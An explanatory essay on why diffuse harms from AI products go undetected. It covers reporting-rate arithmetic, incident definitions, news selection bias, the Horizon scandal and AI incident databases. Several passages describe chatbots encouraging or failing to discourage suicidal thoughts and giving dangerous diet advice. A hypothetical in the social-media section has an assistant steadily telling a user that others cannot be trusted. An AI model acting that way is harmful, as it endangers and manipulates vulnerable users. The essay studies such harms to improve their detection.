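# Detecting diffuse harms from AI products

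## What a diffuse harm is and why nobody sees the pattern

A diffuse harm is one whose cases are spread so thinly across people, places and time that no single observer sees a pattern. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million. Each victim's family knows of one case, the local hospital treats one patient, and a reporter hears one odd story. The company may have a record of every conversation, but it rarely learns what happened to the user afterwards. To detect the harm, somebody has to collect the cases, recognise that they are the same kind of harm, and work out whether the product caused them. Public health agencies have long done this for medicines and infectious diseases. The work is new for AI products, and there is no agreement yet on what to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no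 consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025.

Harm from a widely used product can be spread so thinly that few doctors ever see two cases. If a hypothetical product has 100 million users, spread evenly across 10,000 towns, and harms one user per million each year, there are 100 cases a year, or 0.01 per town. A doctor who treated everyone in one town would wait a century, on average, for a first case. If the cases are independent, the chance that a given town has two in the same year is about 0.01²/2, or one in 20,000. Across all 10,000 towns, that happens about once every two years, and even then the two patients may go to different doctors. If 2 percent of cases are reported to a central collector, it receives about two reports a year.

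This argument depends heavily on the independence assumption. A fault that affected only one language version, or only one school district's software, would produce clusters, which local observers notice much more easily.

### What a count of reports is made of

The calculation is an instance of a simple identity:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

Exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could occur, which people may measure in users, conversations or miles driven. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and the reporting rate is the share of those events that anyone ever reports to the source in question. In the example, 100 million users × one in a million × 0.02 gives two reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw incident counts from any source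 mix these three factors together. A rise in reports can therefore come from any of them:

| What changes | Exposure (users) | Harm rate (per million users a year) | Reporting rate | Expected reports a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 1 | 2% | 2 |
| The product gains users | 200 million | 1 | 2% | 4 |
| The product becomes more harmful | 100 million | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| A news story prompts more people to report | 100 million | 1 | 4% | 4 |
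| The product becomes safer, but gains users and publicity | 300 million | 0.5 | 4% | 6 |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell the three middle rows apart, and would think the bottom row is the worst case even though its product is the safest per user. Drug-safety specialists call the effect of the news story "stimulated reporting."

Something like the bottom row may have happened with chatbots and suicide. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm grew from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, grew from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of bad responses therefore rose by two thirds, while their share fell from 60 percent to a third. These figures extrapolate from one company's data to all chatbots,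 and Mengesha and colleagues have only medium confidence in the trend. After removing duplicates and composite stories from one news-based database, they were left with one suicide for 2024 and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm for 2025. These cases are physical harms rather than bad responses, so the two series don't measure the same thing, but a reader who saw only the news cases could not have guessed how many bad responses there were.

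The reporting rate depends on every step between a harm and its entry in a public database. According to Mengesha and colleagues, somebody must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and pass the record on. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. If half of the cases made it through each of these six steps, only 1.6 percent would reach the end, so the 2 percent in the invented example is not especially pessimistic.

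A *case definition* is the written rule that decides which events count as cases of a given harm. The *background rate* is how often the same event happens to people for reasons unrelated to the product. The identity leaves these events out, so reports that wrongly blame the product for them add to the expected number. A *signal* is a pattern that justifies investigation but does not by itself prove cause, and a *false alarm* is a signal that arose without any change in the harm. Rules that produce fewer false alarms also miss more real changes. Suppose a regulator decides to investigate the invented product whenever it receives four or more reports in a year. With two expected, chance alone will trigger an investigation about one year in seven. If the product becomes twice as harmful, the same rule will miss the change in more than four years out of ten.

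### Three types of diffuse harm

How hard a harm is to detect depends heavily on its background rate, meaning how often it happens anyway. Some harms are so rare and distinctive that almost nothing else causes them. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a man who replaced the chloride in his diet with bromide after consulting ChatGPT. The 60-year-old had bought sodium bromide online, and after three months he arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Bromism, or bromide poisoning, has not been common for many decades (404 Media, *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*). With a background rate that low, two or three more patients with the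 same story would be a strong signal, but only if somebody compared the cases. ChatGPT's role is less certain than the diagnosis because the doctors could not verify the man's exchange with it (BOOM, *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*).

Other products may slightly increase a harm that is already common, such as suicide and self-harm among chatbot users. Mengesha and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025, so that is more than a million people a week. Most of them would presumably have been in distress without a chatbot, and some would have harmed themselves anyway. Families have brought wrongful-death suits, and a court may well establish what a chatbot told one teenager.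 But nobody can tell from a single death, however well documented, whether the product raised the total number.

Suppose the harm in the invented example is a kind of hospital admission that one user in 1,000 has every year for other reasons. The 100 million users then have 100,000 such admissions a year, and the product adds 100. Chance alone moves that total up or down by about 300 from one year to the next. In a town with ten such admissions a year, give or take three, the product would add one per century. Better reporting would not help much, because even a complete list of admissions would look normal. To detect the harm, somebody would have to compare users with similar people who do not use the product, or find a group in which the effect is much larger.

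A slow change may never appear as a distinct event. In August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of doctors' own skill before and after Polish clinics adopted an AI tool for colonoscopy. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) 28.4 percent of the time before the clinics adopted AI and 22.4 percent afterwards, a drop of 6 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network. The Decoder noted that the study covered one AI system and 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres, and that it was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods.

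If the effect is real, though, the doctors and patients involved would probably not have noticed it. The later period contains 648 examinations, or about 34 per endoscopist. At the old rate, each doctor would have found adenomas in nearly ten of those patients, and at the new rate, in between seven and eight. A doctor would be unlikely to notice a difference of about two patients, and a patient whose adenoma was missed would have been told that none was found. Researchers found the drop by pooling the records of four centres and comparing the periods.

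*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a conversation in which an assistant keeps reassuring a user that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is kind and breaks no rule, and the harm, if there is any, lies in the direction of the whole exchange. The paper presents this as a hypothetical scenario, not as evidence that it happens. Cause is also hard to establish when a user grows more isolated while talking to an assistant. The assistant may have isolated the user, the user may have turned to it out of isolation, or both. An investigator also has to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period before measuring anything.

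### One incident or many

Whether a slow change enters the public record depends on how the record-keepers define an incident. The AI Incident Database is a public archive that volunteers and editors build largely from news articles. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs its own monitor, requires actual harm but doesn't limit incidents to single events. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual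 harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" when harm is only plausible, so a near miss can be an incident in the AI Incident Database and a hazard in the OECD's monitor.

Diffuse harms are hard to classify mainly because an incident is defined as an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls its own definition "eventy" and adds a second category, the "issue", for harms that have yet to occur or be detected. Atherton and McGregor now direct editors to file aggregate studies as issues when the studies report a pattern without identifiable cases. That rule makes the colonoscopy study an issue, but the label fits badly because, if the finding is right, the harm has already occurred and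 been detected. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database nevertheless indexes some harms to society as incidents, and calls these perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

Research based on such records has the same gap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists growing dependency and subtle persuasion among the harms its sources probably under-count, because these harms rarely produce a distinct event to report.

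Even when a harm consists of events, an editor must decide whether one fault that harms many people in separate deployments is one incident or many. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could enter the whole scandal as one incident or enter each family's case separately. The database partly addresses this with "variants", which are separate incidents that share a system, causes and kind of harm with a known one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists counting harm across many people or deployments as an unsolved problem.

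The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) treats a financial firm's minor computer failures as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for such repeats every month. The rule works because a bank sees all of its own failures. But a hospital that buys an AI product sees only its own patients, and the second case may well occur at another hospital.

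The right unit to count depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to fix a fault needs one good record of it. Anyone who wants a harm rate has to count harmed people or harmful conversations, whichever unit measures the exposure. If they count faults instead, a fault that injures 100 people this year and 1,000 the next is one incident in both years. Existing records are hard to convert from one unit to the other. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for harmful chatbot responses about self-harm in 2025, they found 12 matching entries, which their software converted into somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Two broad entries accounted for nearly all of those instances.

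Severity ratings have the same weakness. The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades each incident in the database on a five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic, in 13 categories of harm. Its researchers warn in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* that the scale rates incidents one at a time and therefore misses harms that accumulate over many of them, for example when AI gradually replaces workers. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give the example of the sexualised images that users of the chatbot Grok made of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. They judge that a single image might score 2 or 3 out of 5, and all of them together 4 or 5.

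Grouping works in a case like that one because each image can be counted. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms with no clear beginning or end. For these, they propose tracking the rate of harm instead of looking for incidents, much as banks track fraud losses against a baseline and act when the losses leave the tolerated range. That would require AI companies to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously. So far the companies have published occasional snapshots, each with its own definitions.

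## Which harms the news reports and which it leaves out

Most public records of AI harms start from news stories, so reporters and editors largely determine what share of harms gets recorded. Measuring how they choose stories requires a list of events compiled independently of the news. Few AI harms have such a list, but natural disasters and causes of death do, and they supply some of the best evidence on news selection.

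### Disasters on the evening news

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a student at a high school near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. American television networks covered the shooting extensively but not the storm, although they had covered an Indian storm of similar size about a year earlier, when there was less other news. Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, investigated whether this was typical. They searched an archive of network news for coverage of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, counting stories that named both the country and the type of disaster, and found that the networks had covered about one in ten.

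To measure competition from other news, Eisensee and Strömberg counted the minutes that a typical broadcast gave to its top three items. When those items averaged 2.4 more minutes over the 40 days after a disaster, the disaster was about 4 percentage points less likely to be covered. Disasters during the Olympic Games were about 5 points less likely to make the news. The Games do not affect how severe disasters abroad are, so the difference almost certainly comes from competition for airtime. The US government was also about 6 points less likely to send relief during the Games. For disasters that were borderline newsworthy, coverage raised the chance of relief by an estimated 70 points or so, with a standard error of 25.

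Ten times as many deaths raised a disaster's chance of coverage by only about ten percentage points. Ten times as many people injured, homeless or otherwise affected raised it by three, though relief officials responded about equally to both numbers. The type of disaster made a large difference. Networks covered around 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5 percent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. By Eisensee and Strömberg's estimate, a food shortage must kill 38,920 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. That ratio is best not taken literally, because if each tenfold increase in deaths adds only ten points, closing even a 30-point gap takes a thousand times as many deaths. The continent mattered less than the type of disaster, but an African disaster still needed about 45 times as many deaths as a comparable European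 one.

A harm with one case per town would not have been included in this comparison, because the disaster database lists an event only if it reportedly killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. Even among events that met this threshold, the networks ignored nine in ten.

News outlets still favor certain types of disaster, though competition for space may matter less now because news websites, unlike half-hour broadcasts, have no fixed length. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied how 466 news sources in 123 countries covered disasters abroad, using 135 million articles published since 2016. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received disproportionate coverage, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures received less.

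### Causes of death

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) counts the articles that mentioned each of 15 causes of death in the *New York Times*, in the *Washington Post* and on the Fox News website. Together, these causes accounted for 76 percent of US deaths in 2023. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of these deaths and received 7 percent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, though terrorism killed 16 people that year. Mentions are a crude measure, since an article can mention terrorism without reporting a death in the United States. But the three outlets divided their coverage in much the same way despite their political differences, so adding more national outlets to a collection of news stories would probably do little to correct the imbalance.

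The Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death* describes a longer study by Isch (2025), who searched 823,406 articles from major American outlets between 1999 and 2020. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism, so terrorism received about 11,600 times as much coverage per death. Our World in Data also cites Isch for the finding that changes in death rates explain only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to follow trends through the news.

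Our World in Data suggests novelty as one reason for the imbalance. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a daily headline about it would never change. This is plausible, but a murder is also sudden and usually has a named victim and a culprit, and the counts cannot separate the effect of novelty or of a culprit from the rest. If novelty does matter, the first case of a new AI harm is much more likely to make the news than the fiftieth, and coverage could fade while the cases continued.

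### Slow harms and fading attention

Two older ideas imply that the news will neglect diffuse harms. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages. A problem exists for years while only experts care about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident at first that the problem can be solved. People gradually realise how much a solution would require, and they lose interest. Finally the issue fades, with occasional revivals. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon argued that gradual, scattered damage, such as the effects of toxic waste, gets little attention because nothing spectacular happens and because the victims are mostly poor.

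The disaster data test one part of Nixon's argument fairly directly. With the number of deaths held constant, droughts and food shortages received far less coverage than earthquakes. Speed may not be the whole explanation, however, because cold waves are over quickly and Eisensee and Strömberg count their victims among those who lose out too. The lack of dramatic pictures may matter more than the slow pace. The database also leaves out the slowest harms, such as permanent hunger. Eisensee and Strömberg cite the economist Amartya Sen's argument that famines draw attention away from permanent hunger because famines are more dramatic, yet famines were themselves among the least newsworthy natural disasters.

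Downs's cycle is harder to test. Of the disasters that made the network news, 85 percent appeared on only one day, so attention to a single event is brief. But this is little evidence of how long the public cares about an issue, and no evidence of whether the cost of a solution is what puts people off. Eisensee and Strömberg also looked for "disaster fatigue" and found the opposite. A disaster was about 7 percent more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type, on another continent, within the previous three days. Over such a short period, one story seems to make editors more likely to run a similar one. A similar effect could produce a burst of stories about an AI harm whose frequency had not changed.

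### When the local newspaper closes

The reporting rate also depends on whether there is a reporter nearby. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2021) quotes Pew Research Center figures showing that the circulation of local newspapers in the United States fell by nearly half over two decades. In the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2022, Heese and colleagues reported that after a local newspaper closed, violations at the local facilities of publicly listed companies rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent. They found that local economic conditions did not explain the rise, and concluded that companies behave worse when the press no longer watches them.

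Penalties rose much more than violations, which suggests that the violations became more serious, though regulators may also have punished them more harshly. The true increase in misconduct could be larger than the measured one, because regulators can only penalise violations they discover, and they sometimes learn of problems from the press.

When a newspaper closes, harm can therefore become more common while less of it is reported, so a count of news stories might fall as things get worse. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. A chatbot company has no factory in town for a local paper to watch. But a school district, police force or hospital that uses an AI product does operate locally, and a local reporter is well placed to hear about a wrongful arrest or a wrongly cancelled benefit.

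### Counting AI stories and comparing their shares

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* shows how slow harms sometimes get into the news. According to the OECD, it draws on a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. By November 2026 it held about 18,935 incidents and hazards. One entry from that month concerns the possible loss of 800,000 German jobs to AI over 15 years, which became news because the head of the Federal Employment Agency warned about it. Another covers job losses through a survey of American workers. Slow harms apparently need an announcement to become news, so the number of entries about them depends on how many announcements people make.

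The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The share of coverage has grown for some themes, risen and then fallen for others, and declined for still others.

Using shares instead of counts corrects for growth in overall coverage. If newsrooms hire twice as many AI reporters and every theme gets twice as many stories, the counts double but the shares stay the same. But a share can also mislead, because it depends on how many stories the other themes get. If privacy accounts for 100 of 500 stories one year and 150 of 1,500 the next, its share falls from 20 to 10 percent even though the number of privacy stories has grown by half. The number of people harmed could also have grown while the share fell.

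Reading a change in shares as a change in harm assumes that journalists' preference for some themes over others stays constant. Even if journalists were always 100 times more likely to report a deepfake scam than a privacy breach, a doubling of scams relative to breaches would still double the ratio of stories. But Isch found that coverage of a cause of death moves largely independently of the deaths themselves, which suggests that the assumption is a poor one.

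The OECD also calculates incidents as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the monitor's data, reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of AI-related events remained stable. According to the monitor's current page, the share has fallen. Either result weakens the claim that a rising count proves AI is becoming more dangerous, but doesn't show that AI is becoming safer, because the volume of AI news doesn't measure exposure. For example, a month with many stories about product launches and the stock market would lower the incident share even if AI were no safer.

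Counts from the AI Incident Database have risen too, and its editor, Daniel Atherton, attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny (Booth, 2026). *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* also reports that stories about AI-generated misinformation and discrimination became less common in 2025, while those about harmful interactions with chatbots increased. The drop in discrimination stories is weak evidence that algorithms discriminated less that year, because chatbot delusions were a newer story and reporters have limited time.

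Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, looked for changes over time in the database's news reports up to 2024. The three students used software to group reports with similar text and map the groups for successive periods. Robot accidents were prominent from 2015 to 2018 and then faded, while self-driving cars remained a distinct cluster throughout. By 2019 coverage had shifted towards systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and reports about ChatGPT surged in 2023. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline in robot stories to a change in journalists' focus. They may be right, but the maps would look the same if robots had injured fewer people. The number of reports fell in 2022 because the database collected fewer of them. The study does not compare news outlets, so it cannot show which outlets miss which harms.

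Location also affects which AI stories get noticed. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) was meant to cover news worldwide, but its sample contains 4,957 articles from India, 4,846 from the United Kingdom and only 549 from China. Its listed search terms are in English, which may explain much of the gap. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election prompted a search of older local coverage for incidents that foreign media had barely noticed. Kosovo accounted for 14 of the 25 new entries on political manipulation for May to July 2026, and local news had already reported those cases. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

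### How a trade magazine connected the Horizon cases

Journalists can also assemble a pattern that nobody else sees. Horizon, a conventional, non-AI accounting system that the British Post Office used in over 12,000 branches, showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible. Some had to repay small sums and others went to prison, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, and that the inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves as a result.

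In any one place, these prosecutions were even rarer than the harm in the invented example of 10,000 towns. A thousand cases in 12,000 branches over some 16 years is about one per branch every two centuries. Many subpostmasters have since said the Post Office told them nobody else had the problem. Theft or a mistake by the subpostmaster was also an obvious alternative explanation for each shortfall.

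*Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine for IT professionals, first heard from an affected subpostmaster in 2002 but began to investigate only in 2008, after a second approach from a victim, according to its *The British public are waking up to the scandal*. One complaint was apparently not enough for a story, even though the magazine was a good place to send it. Its executive editor, Tony Collins, had already broken several stories about IT errors, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. After a year of work, the magazine published the accounts of seven subpostmasters in May 2009. One of them, Lee Castleton, had gone bankrupt after refusing to pay £27,000 for deficits that appeared over 12 weeks in 2004, Thomson reported in *Bankruptcy, prosecution and disrupted livelihoods*.

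According to Computer Weekly, the subpostmasters' federation did not help them and declined to comment for the investigation, though it might have been expected to notice the pattern. Subpostmasters had formed an action group by September 2009, but by the magazine's account the affair did not reach the front page of a national newspaper until February 2022, the week victims began telling their stories to the public inquiry.

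The case for specialist reporters applies quite well to AI. A reporter who covers one kind of technology is more likely to receive a second letter about the same harm, and to remember the first. The publicity can then prompt more victims to come forward, which helps investigators find cases. But because publicity increases reporting, investigators can't use the number of reports to tell whether the harm is becoming more common.

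The subpostmasters had advantages that many people harmed by AI lack. They knew which system had produced the shortfall, they could give a specific sum and date, and they belonged to a profession whose members could find one another. Someone arrested after a false facial-recognition match may be in a similar position. But a patient whose doctor has become slightly worse at finding adenomas has no reason to write to a magazine. Even in the Horizon affair, seven accounts could only justify an investigation. Somebody had to examine the records of the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, to find out how often the system failed.

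## AI incident databases built from news and public submissions

*Computer Weekly* heard from one Horizon victim years before a second got in touch. An incident database lets people who notice such a case record it publicly, categorize it, and check whether it resembles an earlier one, so they don't have to rely on one magazine's staff to remember it. Four general databases do this for AI harms. Nearly all their entries come from the news, which neglects slow and scattered harms, so these harms are underrepresented in the databases too.

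### From news story to database entry

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let AI software transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. After kidney stone surgery in March, she read the specialist's letter to her GP, which falsely said that she microdosed mushrooms and suggested this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidneys. She worried that other patients might never notice such mistakes in their records, according to the ABC News story quoted in jmason.ie's *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated* (2026). ABC published the story on 14 August 2026, and five weeks later it became Incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database. There would have been no story or database entry if Green had not read the letter to her GP.

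The AI Incident Database depends on people to find and sort its material. Anyone can submit an article through a web form. An editor then checks it against the database's growing set of rules and either attaches it to an existing incident or gives it a new incident number. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident. Most submitters had sent a single report, but a handful had sent hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. One of these prolific submitters said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much coverage it received.

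On 21 September 2026, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697, about a police officer in California who had used a network of licence-plate readers to follow a woman he was seeing. A few days earlier, the database had added an October 2022 story about a police lieutenant in Kansas who had used the same company's readers to follow his estranged wife. Few readers of either local story would have known about the other case, so a database ought to make it possible to connect them. But the Kansas case was added almost four years late, and anyone who counted entries by the date of addition would have seen two cases in one week.

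Software chooses the stories for the OECD's monitor, without an editor. According to the OECD's published method, the monitor starts with the events that its news service has tagged as AI-related, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one uses short summaries to sort the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article from its text, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model uses three articles from prominent outlets to write the title, summary and details such as the type of harm. To merge duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new entry belongs with any of them.

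The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. The short window suits a robotaxi crash better than a harm that comes to light slowly. If a newspaper followed up on Green's case two months later, the monitor could easily record a second incident.

Automation makes the OECD's monitor much larger than the AI Incident Database. The monitor's total rose from about 17,048 in mid-September 2026 to about 18,712 by the end of October, or some 37 a day. The AI Incident Database's editors added 108 entries in the three months to January 2026, according to Atherton, and 148 in the three months to July, or fewer than two a day. Much of the difference comes from what the OECD counts. Its October entries include Poland's purchase of military drones and Google's release of a new model, both listed as hazards.

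The automatic labels also contain mistakes. The monitor lists as an incident an experiment in which an AI system guided an injection into a mouse's brain, though its own summary mentions no reported harm. Two entries from 30 October concern the same theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to one, the hackers used AI to find weaknesses and launder the money, but according to the other, human hackers acted without AI. At least one entry must be wrong, and readers cannot tell from the total of 18,712 how many others are.

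The AIAAIC Repository covers "AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies", a wider subject than harm from AI. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open, public-interest resource. Members of the public can propose cases through a form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, that asks for a short description and a date. Reviewers check submissions against the repository's criteria and are particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies to which a system's secrecy contributed. The repository had more than 1,000 entries according to an older description, beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, and has presumably grown since.

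The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and classify each incident by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. MIT's researchers say the model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. They also report that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The tracker collects no cases of its own, so even if the classification is accurate, it can't correct for incidents the database's editors never received. If newspapers are more likely to cover deepfakes than false medical notes, deepfakes will be overrepresented in the tracker's charts.

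### A comparison with compulsory collision reports

Few AI harms have an official count to check a news-based database against. Self-driving car collisions in California are an exception, because state law requires every company testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report a collision within ten days or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on autonomous vehicles. The paper gives the overlap between the two sources as 85 months, but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

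The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the state recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Newspapers might have been slow to report collisions, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The correlation was highest with a delay of two months, but it was still only 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

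Abraham and colleagues then assigned each month in each series to one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The two series were in the same phase 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and a month without incidents belongs to a phase that the official series never entered. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. This is slightly stronger agreement than the kappa reflects, but still too weak to base a decision on.

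In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet the average for autonomous vehicles in the AI Incident Database was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to the burst of media coverage, though it was well within the range of chance. Either way, a reader of the database would have had no sign that a large source of collisions had disappeared.

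A program that searched both series for lasting changes in their averages found five in the official record and three in the database, but only two changes coincided across the two series.

At least nine in ten of the official collisions have no entry of their own in the database, because Abraham and colleagues had 793 state reports and the database held only 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents for the whole period since July 2014. Many of the missing collisions were presumably too minor for any reporter to cover. Whether they count as missed depends on whether one goes by the database's written rule or its practice. The written rule includes harm or near harm to property, so a dented bumper arguably qualifies. In practice, a collision is included only if somebody publishes a story about it and somebody else submits the story.

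Many of the 75 incidents would not belong in the Californian record. Some involved Tesla cars under a driver's supervision, some happened in other states, and some were not collisions, such as the Waze app's navigation during a 2017 wildfire. Even if the database had captured every serious robotaxi crash in California, these entries would have made its monthly totals differ from the state's.

Small counts also lower the correlation. If the official count averaged 11 collisions a month with a standard deviation of 5, and the database picked up a random 7 percent of them, the two counts would have a correlation of only about 0.4, because chance would largely determine which months the selected collisions came from. That makes 0.4 a fairer benchmark than 1. The actual correlation of 0.123 is still lower, so biased selection and different definitions probably both contributed.

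Monthly totals cannot show how much each cause contributed, but someone could find out by checking whether the database includes each Californian collision that injured a person. If it included most of them, it would be a decent record of serious crashes, and the poor correlation would mainly reflect minor collisions and Teslas. If most were missing, its users would have a much bigger problem, because robotaxis in San Francisco get about as much press attention as any AI product, and harms that happen in private would surely be recorded even less often.

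Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more by reading the entries than by counting them. They picked out Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, and Cruise's arrival in 2022 and departure in 2023, from the articles alone, and they say this identified two of the most important shifts. Their argument is plausible, but they had already analysed the official data. A proper test would give the entries to experts who had not seen that data.

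### What one entry stands for

The AI Incident Database's batch for May to July 2026 has one entry for a Florida couple whom scammers targeted with an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy, and another for a Florida family with a different missing dog. It has only one entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. All three appear in Atherton's list. Counting entries would make missing-dog scams appear twice as common as wrongful bans.

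Editors often have no better option than to group several events into one entry. Paeth and colleagues explain that reports about crashes of the same car model may lack the details an editor needs to tell one crash from another. An official investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents therefore became one entry. Disinformation campaigns are even harder to divide, because they change over time, cross borders and have no obvious end, and journalists may already have merged many episodes into one story.

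Composite entries are especially troublesome for diffuse harms. Cases similar to Green's false medical note have been reported elsewhere. According to the OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), Ontario's auditor general found that most of the AI note-taking tools approved for doctors produced inaccurate, incomplete or invented notes. The OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026) describes similar complaints from clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in California. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that a man in London was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-generated summary falsely listed him as diabetic. Health service officials called that case a one-off human error.

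The "one-off" explanation is less convincing to someone who knows all four cases than to someone who knows only the London one. A search for false medical notes would find two individual patients, an unknown number of patients in California, and an audit of software for a whole province. These cases are enough for a signal and for asking hospitals to check a sample of notes, but they can't be added up because they count different things.

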